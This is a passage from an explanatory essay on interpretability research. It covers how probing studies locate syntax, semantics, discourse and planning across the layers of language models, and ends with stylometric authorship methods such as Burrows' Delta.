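| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntactic | 9 |
| Subject number | Whether the subject is singular or plural | Semantic | 6 |
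| Object number | Whether the object is singular or plural | Semantic | 7 |
| Tense | The tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Semantic | 9 |
| Odd man out | Whether a noun or verb is a random replacement | Semantic | 12 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT keeps surface information in its lower layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The surface tasks do come first, but the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap almost completely, and only the odd-man-out task peaks near the top. The labels are also questionable. Subject number is classed as semantic, but agreement depends on it, and many linguists would call it grammar.

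*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the more careful and more influential study. Its title refers to older language software in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers had come to follow the same order, though nobody had designed them to.

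They used eight tasks. In the ferry passage, the part-of-speech task would be to label "ferry" as a noun, and the constituent task to label "the mail" as a noun phrase. The dependency task would be to mark "mail" as the object of "carried", and the entity task to label "Thursdays" as a date. The semantic role task would be to identify the mail as the thing carried, and the coreference task to match "the ferry" in the second paragraph to the one in the first. The last two tasks covered finer properties of roles, such as whether a participant acted deliberately, and relations between nouns, such as cause and effect.

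BERT had learned its weights from 3.3 billion words of English, and the researchers kept those weights fixed. They gave each probe activations only for the words it had to label. To identify the mail's role, a probe therefore had to find the relevant context in the activations for "carried" and "mail".

Tenney and colleagues located each kind of information in two ways. In one, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights during training:

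$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the activation for token i at layer ℓ, the weights s^(ℓ) are positive and add up to one, and γ is an overall scale. Layer 0 is the token's stored vector, before any processing, and L is 24 for the larger BERT, which is used for the main results. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights, Σ ℓ·s^(ℓ).

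The other method was cumulative scoring. The researchers trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the full network. The gain from a layer, Δ^(ℓ), is how much the score improves when the probe gets access to that layer. The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

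The formula leaves out what a probe can already do at layer 0, which is sometimes most of the task. For example, the probes got 89% of part-of-speech labels right without any context.

Tenney and colleagues reported the same order on both measures: parts of speech, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT gave the same general order, with tasks at similar relative depths. This is close to the textbook pipeline and would be good evidence for a depth hierarchy. (Their abstract also places entities between parsing and semantic roles, but many entities could be labelled correctly from layer 1, so that task fits the sequence less well.)

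For many tasks, the biggest gains came within the first seven layers, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for many examples and only the harder ones need the later layers. Syntactic information was also easier to locate in particular layers than semantic information. For noun relations and the finer role properties, the mixing weights were nearly equal across all layers.

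Individual sentences didn't always follow the pipeline either. For a baseball report that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe labelled Toronto as a place in the early layers of the 12-layer BERT. After the semantic-role probe identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, the entity label changed to an organisation, meaning the team. Similarly, in "china today blacked out a cnn interview", probes first labelled "today" as a date and later labelled "china today" as the name of a broadcaster.

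Tenney and colleagues take these examples to show that higher-level information can revise lower-level decisions. If so, BERT isn't a one-way pipeline, and "patterns of patterns" is too simple a description even of single sentences. But the traces show only the order in which the probes changed their answers. Both probes could have been responding to "playoffs" and "six hits", without the entity label depending on the role. To find out whether it does, someone would have to change the role information and see whether the entity label changed too.

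### Averages over layers

Niu and colleagues reexamined both 2019 studies and found the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive. They first measured how well the order of the best layers in Jawahar's results matched the order surface, syntactic, semantic, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.596 over all ten tasks, but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word identity. When Niu and colleagues gave each task its own layer, chosen to keep the probes as accurate as possible overall, the correlation fell from 0.455 to 0.049. Jawahar's results therefore separate the surface tasks from the rest, but barely separate grammar from meaning.

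Some differences between layers were also tiny. Accuracy on the tense task varied by at most 0.3% from layer 6, in the middle, to layer 11, near the top, so layer 9's best score means very little.

On Tenney's data, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the textbook order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). Part of the reason is that if a task's weights are equal across layers 0 to 24, its centre of gravity is exactly 12, the midpoint of the network.

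The strong result has a problem too. For every task, the largest single gain came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came in the very first. The expected layers are higher because of small gains further up. Suppose a probe gains 0.10 at layer 1, 0.02 at layer 2 and 0.03 at layer 10. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1(0.10) + 2(0.02) + 10(0.03)}{0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03} = \frac{0.44}{0.15} \approx 2.9$$

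In this example, the probe doesn't improve at layer 3, and two-thirds of its improvement comes at layer 1. If the last gain came at layer 20 instead, the expected layer would rise to 4.9, even though the gains at layers 1 and 2 would be the same. A task can therefore rank as "late" because a minority of hard examples are solved gradually over many layers. Niu and colleagues found that the textbook order correlated almost as strongly with how evenly a task's gains were spread (r = −0.869) as with the expected layer. They argue that the data fit equally well with a network that holds surface, syntactic and semantic information together throughout its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

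They also object that layer numbers are only ranks, so averaging them is a statistical fallacy. This is less convincing, because each layer is a step of computation and steps can reasonably be counted. The spread is the bigger problem, because it is compatible with a weak depth hierarchy, in which coreference needs extra layers more often than parts of speech do, but not with distinct stages that finish one after another.

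Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to put on each layer and each word for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each, giving 600 results per task. Across these results, the correlation with the pipeline order was 0.503 with the surface tasks included and 0.134 without them. The most heavily weighted layer varied with the sentence, the random seed and the amount of training. The most heavily weighted words were much more consistent and made linguistic sense: the verb for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for inverted clauses.

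The one exception was tree depth, where the probe attended to different words at different layers. Prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3. Both are parts of speech, which the textbook pipeline puts in a single stage, so even one stage seems to span several layers of BERT.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, and with enough parameters and examples it can learn a task that the network never learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "ferry" might always be category 17 and "mail" always category 4. No network could have learned these labels from English, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. The gap between a probe's scores on the real task and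 the control task is called its selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control task, its success is weak evidence about the network. If the control score is 70% instead, the activations probably make parts of speech easy to read. Allen-Zhu and Li probed untrained networks for a related reason.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2020. BERT's representations of a sentence are determined by its words, so no layer can add information about its grammar. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle parse the sentence from layer 0. On this view, probing is still useful, but it measures how easily a property can be extracted from a given layer. A depth hierarchy would then mean that the network gradually makes abstract properties easier to extract, and results about "where syntax is" would depend partly on the kind of probe.

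### Readable but not needed

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. The network might compute it as a by-product, or might have used it several layers earlier and left it in the residual stream. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers usually delete the direction the probe found and check whether the network gets worse at its task.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared the two measurements at every layer of three pretrained models. Jiang trained each model further, four times, to read a string of brackets and report how deeply nested each position was. Bracket nesting is a very simple kind of hierarchical structure. Pythia is a family of open transformers, and Mamba is a network that carries a running memory forward instead of using attention. Layers in the table are numbered from 0.

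| Model | Number of layers | Layer the probe read best | Layer where deletion cost most | Accuracy lost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 points |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 points |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 points |

In all three, the most damaging deletion was at a layer well before the one where the probe did best. At Mamba's layer 23, the probe read nesting depth with 99.0% accuracy, yet deleting the direction caused a loss of only 0.67 points. The losses varied by around 20 points between training runs, so the gap between the layers is more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

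But Jiang's main argument is that this kind of deletion doesn't test whether the model needs the information, because the information is still there afterwards. Suppose a network stores the same number y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. When Jiang trained new probes after the deletion, they recovered the original accuracy nearly every time. The losses in the table therefore measure how much disturbing each layer harms the model's performance.

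A stronger method deletes one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe does better than guessing. On the parity task (whether the number of ones is odd or even), deleting up to 256 directions removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed 2.4%. The model therefore used the information the probes could read, although single deletions had suggested otherwise. In one run of a small four-layer Mamba, however, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%. The model still solved the task perfectly well, so it evidently didn't need the information in the form the probe could read.

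These numbers can't be assumed to hold for English grammar, because the tasks are artificial and the models were trained specifically on them. But they show that the layer with the best probe score for a property isn't necessarily where the network computes or uses it. This undermines any depth hierarchy based on probe scores alone, including the BERT pipeline. Showing how a model computes agreement requires a different kind of experiment, circuit tracing.

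### Phrases before clauses, in BERT

*Derivational Probing* improves on the older work by comparing parts of a single tree instead of tasks as different as coreference and parts of speech. The researchers took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The film received positive reviews from critics", and applied the structural probe cumulatively, layer by layer. They compared the links inside small phrases ("positive" to "reviews") with the links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it ("film" and "reviews" to "received").

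In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the main verb, for all four sentence types they studied. This is the bottom-up order that the explanation predicts, and probably the best evidence from probing for that explanation. But it relies on the expected layer, which has the weaknesses that Niu and colleagues pointed out. Links inside a phrase also tend to join words that are closer together, so the order may partly reflect distance in the text rather than height in the tree.

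The same method gave a different result on GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current models do. Its expected layers for phrases and for whole clauses were close together, which suggests that it builds both in parallel. GPT-2 reads from left to right, which may explain the difference. When it processes "film", it has no access to the later word "received", so no layer can link the two at that token. It therefore builds much of the structure from word to word instead of from layer to layer, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't track that process. The bottom-up order may therefore be a property of BERT more than of language models in general.

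They also found that the 12-layer BERT tended to make agreement errors when it linked subject and verb too early, and the 24-layer version when it linked them too late. They propose that there is an optimal range of layers for this step, but this is a guess based on only 16 and 17 errors. The two errors they illustrate aren't typical agreement mistakes either, because in both ("The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" is one) the nearest noun is also plural and would have given the right verb.

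### Grammar and meaning in current models

Wang and colleagues probed six newer models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They made corrupted copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies. The probe was better than the models' own probabilities at identifying real grammatical errors in collections made by linguists. It was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was detecting something closer to grammar than to likelihood. A probe trained only on English also worked in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe had an 83% chance of ranking a grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities.

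The middle layers generally gave the best results, as in BERT, but information about grammar was spread across most of the layers. Wang and colleagues trained probes on small random samples of units from the whole network, and these probes still performed well above chance.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to separate grammar from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To study grammar, they collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases. For each set of pairs, they then measured whether sentences that were close neighbours in one half had partners that were close neighbours in the other. The measure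 is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

For shared grammar, the score was above 0.7 at every layer. For shared meaning, it was low in the early layers, peaked in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last. Two smaller models gave broadly similar results, although in one of them, Gemma3-12b, the peak for meaning came earlier and a dip followed. So meaning becomes prominent later than grammar, as the pipeline predicts, but grammar remains prominent too. The early score for grammar may also be weaker evidence of sentence structure than it seems. The pairs share a sequence of word classes, and most word classes are readable before any layer has run, as the 89% in BERT showed. Detecting that both sentences begin with an article and an adjective, for example, requires little sentence structure.

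Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the activations for sentences with the same grammar, which should cancel out their different meanings. Separately, they averaged the activations for translations of one sentence into six languages, which should leave mostly its meaning. They then removed each average from a sentence's activations. Removing the meaning average hardly affected the grammar score, but removing the grammar average lowered the meaning score, especially in the central layers, as one would expect if meaning is built on grammar.

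A second test doesn't support that reading. The researchers checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches. The rate was 85% in the intact activations, fell to 66% after they removed meaning, and rose to 90% after they removed grammar. Neither test can establish composition, because the researchers edited copies of the activations and never ran the rest of the model on the result.

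Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, tested the effect of deletions, but only in BERT. Penn co-wrote the 2022 critique of the pipeline, and here he and his colleagues defend a version of the pipeline without using probes. They call a token a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way as its own tend to be short. In the early layers of five models, including recent ones from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function words, such as "the" and "and". This pattern faded in deeper layers.

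They then set these vectors to zero in versions of BERT trained for particular tasks. At layer 1, this cut accuracy at labelling parts of speech to 6.8%, while zeroing the same number of random vectors left it at 74.0%. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell less, to 61.1% against 77.9% for random vectors. At layer 12, where the authors zeroed vectors with the opposite, attracting effect, judging reviews suffered far more than labelling parts of speech. (Some of the figures must be wrong. The paper gives 94.9% for labelling parts of speech after a deletion at layer 10, but 91.5% for the intact model.)

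This is limited causal evidence that BERT processes grammar early and meaning late. Labelling parts of speech is one of the easiest grammatical tasks, and whether a word is a function word depends mostly on the word itself. The result is consistent with BERT sorting words into classes in its first layers, but it doesn't show that BERT finishes parsing there or that the later layers use the parse.

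Models may also differ in which layers carry the same information. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell idioms such as "bite the bullet" from plain sentences in two models with about a billion parameters each. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe did best in layers 12 to 16, with 97.5% accuracy. In Gemma-3-1B, it did best at the input, with 85%, and fell to near chance by the end. These figures amount to 39 and 34 correct answers out of only 40 sentences, and a probe could recognize many of the idioms from their words alone.

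A much larger survey, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), found more regularity. It used over 54,000 probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. Its 24 tasks involved classifying texts in 31 languages, so they concern meaning and topic more than syntax. Probes performed best around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near the halfway point in the other two families.

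Depth alone made only a modest difference. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the end changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, depending on the model. Reading a rescaled copy of the stream partway through that same layer, after its attention step, improved on the usual final reading by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The final layer is used to predict the next token, and in all nine models a layer nearer the middle was better for classifying whole texts. If later layers were always more abstract, the final layer should have been the best place to read what a text is about.

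## Paragraph and discourse structure

Researchers can compare a network's representation of a single sentence with a parse tree that most linguists would accept. There is much less agreement about what a network should represent in longer passages. It is also easy to confuse representing what the next paragraph is about with representing how that paragraph is organised.

### Relations, topics and orders

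Discourse structure is how clauses, sentences and paragraphs relate to one another. Perhaps the best-known account is Rhetorical Structure Theory, which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s. It splits a text into elementary units, usually clauses, and joins them by relations such as cause, contrast and elaboration. In most relations one unit, the nucleus, carries the main point and the other, the satellite, supports it. Joined units can be joined again to form a tree. *Disco-RAG* (2026) briefly summarizes the theory and says this tree reflects what the writer is trying to communicate.

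The ferry passage has five units. "Which nobody on the island could play" elaborates on the list of cargo. "In March the company cancelled the ferry" gives the cause of what comes next, and "so" marks the relation. The last two units form a contrast, because the mail still comes and the doctor doesn't, although the writer joins them with "and" rather than "but". Another analyst could reasonably call them a list, and disagreements like this are common. The whole first paragraph is background to the second.

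The tree leaves out some things a reader would notice. It doesn't directly record topic, so a third paragraph about the island's school would need a separate note that the subject had changed. It also records little about conventional order, such as the way essays usually state a claim and then support it. If the ferry passage opened with "The island is worse off than it was", everything after that would support the claim. Moving that sentence to the end would keep the same relation but make a different kind of paragraph.

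A language model might represent that a consequence should come next, that the topic is transport, or that a claim still needs support. It could use any of these to predict the next word. An experiment that finds one of these representations doesn't show that the model has the others.

### Discourse probes

*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) was the first broad survey and is now mostly of historical interest. Koto and colleagues trained probes on each layer of seven models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, GPT-2, BART and T5. Each model had 12 layers. In BART and T5, the first six are the encoder, which reads the input, and the last six are the decoder, which generates text. The table gives the results for English.

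| Task | What the probe has to do | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | Pick the real next sentence out of four | At least 80% correct, except in T5 and the early layers of BERT and ALBERT |
| Sentence order | Put 3 to 7 shuffled sentences back in order | Rank correlation of about 0.4 at best |
| Connective | Choose a word such as "while" or "although" to join two clauses | BART's encoder ahead of most models; BERT and ALBERT weak in early layers |
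| Nucleus | Say which of two units carries the main point | Similar to connectives |
| Relation | Name the relation between two units | Similar to connectives |
| Segmentation | Split a text into elementary units | Best in RoBERTa and BART's first few layers |
| Story ending | Choose the better of two endings for a four-sentence story | Improves with depth in all models |

For most tasks, the scores went up and down from layer to layer, and the layers where discourse information was easiest to read differed between models. Averaged over the tasks, BERT did best in layers 7 to 10, ELECTRA in its last three layers, and ALBERT only in its last. Koto and colleagues also tested a larger BERT and versions trained on Chinese, German and Spanish. For each task, the scores followed much the same pattern across the layers of these models, so the best layers seem to depend more on the task and the type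 of model than on the language.

A probe can often do the first task, picking the next sentence, by matching its topic to the sentences before it. Topic is much less help in the second task, ordering sentences from the same passage, and every model struggled with it. Scores also fell as the number of sentences grew. Koto and colleagues concluded that the models were ineffective at representing discourse over several sentences, though these are small models from 2020 or earlier, and larger ones may do better.

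The results for newer models are smoother. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, tested 23 models on about 224,000 labelled relations between two stretches of text, in 13 languages. The linguists who labelled the texts followed several rival theories, so the researchers first mapped the labels onto a common set of 17. Their probe used attention scores rather than the residual stream. For each attention head, it took the strongest score within each stretch and the strongest between the two.

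The best probe, on the 35-billion-parameter model Aya-23, identified about 58% of the relations correctly. An older system trained on the same data scored 47.9%, but it scored 17.8 points higher when the researchers trained a separate version for each dataset. When the probe used one layer of Aya-23 at a time, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell by 5 to 10% for many of the European languages, and it fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai.

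If longer patterns needed deeper layers, changes of topic should become readable at later layers than contrasts between neighbouring clauses. In Aya-23, the relations that manage topics were most readable around layers 5 to 15, and contrasts around layers 10 to 20. This result doesn't support a hierarchy of scale, but because the two ranges overlap, it isn't strong evidence against one.

These probes can also identify many relations from a single word, such as "because", that largely indicates the relation. Eichin and colleagues note that relations without such a word are considerably harder to identify. Scores were low at every layer for explanations and evaluations, which readers often have to infer.

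### What the paragraph break holds

Besides naming relations, researchers can look for paragraph structure by trying to recover the coming paragraph from a model's activations. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Parascopes*, mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small 28-layer model from Meta. They had it write about a million texts and examined its activations at the paragraph breaks, before it had written any of the next paragraph.

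They built two decoders. One, the continuation decoder, needs no training. They give a fresh copy of the model a prompt that contains only a paragraph break, replace the activations at that break with the ones from the original text, and have the copy generate up to 128 tokens. The copy is never given the original text, so if its output is about the same subject, the information almost certainly came from the transplanted activations.

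The other decoder uses SONAR, a separate model that compresses a text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn the vector back into text. Using 100,000 examples, the researchers trained a linear map from the outputs of Llama's last 12 layers to the SONAR vector for the next paragraph. SONAR then converted the predicted vector into text.

The table compares the decoded paragraphs with the ones the model then wrote. Similarity is the average cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Another language model judged subject and detail.

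| What produced the paragraph | Similarity | At least a related subject | Some supporting facts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Blank prompt plus the first 5 tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Trained decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| The model again, with the full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Encoding the real paragraph with SONAR and decoding it again gave a similarity of 0.94, so SONAR itself loses little information. The trained decoder was good at recovering a paragraph's subject but bad at recovering its facts. For example, it turned a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto into one about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The continuation decoder was less reliable but recovered more detail when it worked. For a paragraph on migraine triggers, it wrote about sleep schedules.

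The activations at the break hold information about what comes next, but not necessarily about the whole paragraph. Five revealed tokens were enough for a similarity of 0.50, because much of a paragraph can be predicted from its opening words. If the activations held only a good guess at those words, the continuation decoder could write them and continue from there. The trained decoder's results might have a similar explanation, since its map could learn which subjects usually follow which openings. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that a sufficiently complex probe could infer a plan that the model doesn't have.

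The scores also measure the next paragraph's topic, not its organisation. A paragraph that supports a claim about migraines and one that disputes it could both score full marks for subject. In one of the published examples, neither decoder recovered the subject, but both produced a concluding paragraph, like the original. This may mean that the activations represented the paragraph's role, or only that its first words were likely to be "In conclusion".

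To find out which layers mattered, the researchers asked a larger, 42-layer model for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They took the activations at the paragraph break from both versions, combined the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other, and checked which topic the continuation decoder wrote about. Layers up to about 25 made little difference. Layers 25 to 35, roughly 60 to 80% of the way through the model, made the most. The last layer had a smaller effect, probably only on the first word.

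That is later than the layers where Eichin and colleagues' probes levelled off, and it fits a depth hierarchy in which the next topic becomes available late. But the result comes from one pair of topics, and the prompt named both in advance. The model could therefore have retrieved the second topic from the prompt when it was needed, rather than inferring it from the first paragraph.

The timing fits this too. Across 20 pairs of topics in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the decoded text's average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 in the tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. When the researchers inserted a break five tokens early, the similarity there was 0.45. The break itself seems to prompt the model to bring in the next topic, although the effect varied a lot, and Pochinkov and colleagues say it doesn't happen in general.

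Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the activations at the end of the prompt. Only 54% of the decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately, and only 24% shared even minimal detail. An outline on student debt was decoded as a list that repeated "Increased Expenditure" over and over. They suggest that a model this small may not plan a whole text, or that a linear map can't recover the plan if it does.

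### How far ahead models plan

Pochinkov and colleagues define a plan as any information about later text that researchers can decode before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) cite this work in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and object to the definition. They point out that when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the continuation is predictable, but the model doesn't need a plan to write it. They count something as planning only if a representation of a later word or idea causes the model both to produce that word or idea and to write the words in between so that they lead up to it.

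Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter model usually did so, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so the model was using them. This task requires planning across only one word. Rhyming couplets require more, and even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing them.

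*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case in computer code. When a model was partway through writing a function that builds the largest number from some digits, a feature promoted the word "sort" a few tokens before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different solution that didn't use sorting.

Exact words quickly become unpredictable further ahead in a text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that linear probes for future tokens in general text became steadily less accurate with distance in all three models tested. Eight tokens ahead, which is less than one of the ferry writer's sentences, the probes did about as well as guessing from how common each word is. A probe could still detect a topic from further away, because many different words are compatible with it.

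How far a model looks ahead also depends on what it has learned to do. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers and measured how much information a model's activations on the prompt shared with its activations at each later token. On strings from a context-free grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path between two points in a network, the shared information stayed high along the path, and on short paths it was higher for the second step than for the first. A model can evidently produce hierarchical text with little planning, so a well-organised paragraph is not proof that the model planned it.

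Some evidence suggests that language models represent roughly where a longer text is going. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen models while they reasoned in writing through 12 kinds of problem. When the model had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, probes for the answer were about 50% accurate until the last count, then more than 90% accurate. On easier questions, probes could roughly predict the answer from early activations. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) uses probes on the prompt to predict general properties of the reply, such as its length. It treats their success as a sign of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen's objection applies here. A request for a limerick already indicates how long the reply will be, so a probe could predict the length even if the model hadn't planned it.

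So models may represent a topic and roughly where the text is heading, but these experiments give little evidence that they follow an outline. A model can still produce a well-organised paragraph by predicting, at each point, what kind of sentence should come next given the sentences so far.

### Are paragraphs built from sentences?

None of this shows where the paragraph patterns come from. If a model composes them from sentence patterns, disturbing the sentence patterns should change the paragraph patterns too. The closest work to such a test is *Discursive Circuits*, in which Miao and Kan (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that process relations such as cause and contrast.

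Researchers trained GPT-2 further on a task in which it reads a clause and a connective, then chooses between two continuations. The right choice is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". After this training, the model chose correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each connection between the model's components affected its choice. About 200 connections, roughly 0.2% of the total, were enough to restore around 90% of the full model's preference for the right answer. The same number of randomly chosen connections restored almost none of it.

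Miao and Kan then found circuits for five simpler features of language: words with opposite meanings, words with similar meanings, negation, modality ("might", "must") and coreference. The connections unique to the discourse circuits ran mainly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20, and none were in the lower layers. Miao and Kan conclude that the lower layers handle general linguistic features and that abstract discourse relations emerge in higher layers.

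This is consistent with composition, but two circuits can share a connection without one depending on what the other computes. Miao and Kan didn't test for dependence by, say, removing the circuit for negation to see whether contrast failed. Among the 13 relations they studied, any two circuits shared 80 to 120 of their 200 strongest connections, yet the amount of overlap did not correlate with how well one relation's circuit worked for another (r = −0.007), which is a reason for caution in interpreting overlap. The five features also concern word meaning and reference more than grammar. The study therefore provides some evidence that discourse relations are built on simpler features, but almost none that they are built on parse trees.

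In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) used a task in which the model has to combine information, because no single word determines the answer. The model fills a blank with "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning". The answer changes if "so" replaces "yet". It changes again if the first clause describes something bad ("She breaks rules, so she was *unable* to join the team"), and once more if that clause contains "not".

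In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, patching the attention output at "so" or "yet" changed the answer when done in the early to middle layers. Patching at the last token of the prompt had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer around layer 15. The model apparently processes the connective where it occurs and combines the result with the rest of the sentence about halfway through its layers. Mistral-7B behaved similarly.

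I would call this a modest kind of composition, because the model works out an outcome from a connective and whether the first clause describes something good or bad. The relation is between two clauses of one sentence, and Bhattacharyya and Wein checked only 30 test examples by hand. Nobody in these studies damaged a model's representation of subjects and objects and then checked whether the model could still tell a consequence from a contrast. In the ferry passage, a model would need to know that the company cancelled the ferry and not the reverse, but it could probably guess that from the words alone.

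Some people who have studied the stories that chatbots write doubt that story structure is syntax on a larger scale. They think a network handles syntax fairly directly, while a story's sentences have to follow a route from an opening situation through a disturbance to a resolution. The model wouldn't need to store that route as a set of rules, because it could adapt stories it has seen and change whatever no longer fits. For example, if a lazy prince replaces a princess who calms a dragon by singing, someone else will have to deal with the dragon.

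Koto and colleagues' results fit this view loosely, since choosing a story's ending was the one task that improved with depth in every model. But choosing an ending also takes knowledge of how people behave, which could account for the improvement. The change of hero doesn't require a representation of the whole story either. If the model represents the prince as lazy, that one feature could affect word choice in every sentence about him, including the one in which he sends for his knights.

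## Style and authorial voice

The evidence mostly favours the view that an author's voice is a long list of small habits, which a network can learn separately and add together. If voice were instead the top level of a hierarchy, above sentences and paragraphs, nobody could recognise a writer without first working out the structure of the writing. Statisticians have recognised writers since the 1960s by counting small words. However, the experiments share a weakness, because a text's subject is easily mistaken for its style.

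### Counting small words

The best-known case is the *Federalist* papers, essays published in 1787 and 1788 to support the new United States constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote them under one pen name, and historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Because the two men covered the same subjects in similar long sentences, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared their function words in 1963. These are words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which have a grammatical role but little meaning. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many such words and attributed all twelve essays to Madison.

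In 2002 John Burrows turned the idea into a simple general method called Delta. For each of the most common words, it takes the word's rate f in text A, subtracts the average rate μ across a collection of texts, and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how much that rate varies between texts. Delta is the average difference between two texts on this scale:

$$z_i(A) = \frac{f_i(A) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert z_i(A) - z_i(B) \rvert$$

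Suppose an unsigned letter turns up on the island, and either the ferry writer or the schoolteacher wrote it. The table gives invented rates per thousand words.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Letter | Ferry writer | Schoolteacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 | 64 | 60 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| so | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The letter's z-scores are 1.0, −1.0 and 1.5. The ferry writer's are 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, so Delta is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33. The schoolteacher's are 0, 1.0 and −0.5, which gives (1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0)/3, or about 1.67. The ferry writer is the better guess. The letter and the schoolteacher differ by 8 on "the" and by 4 on "so", but "so" adds twice as much to Delta because its rate varies less from text to text.

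Shuffling all the words in the letter wouldn't change its Delta, so the method uses no sentence structure. It also wouldn't pick up the ferry writer's habit of ending a paragraph on an anticlimax. The method needs a fair amount of text, because a word that a writer uses four times per thousand will be missing from most 25-word messages.

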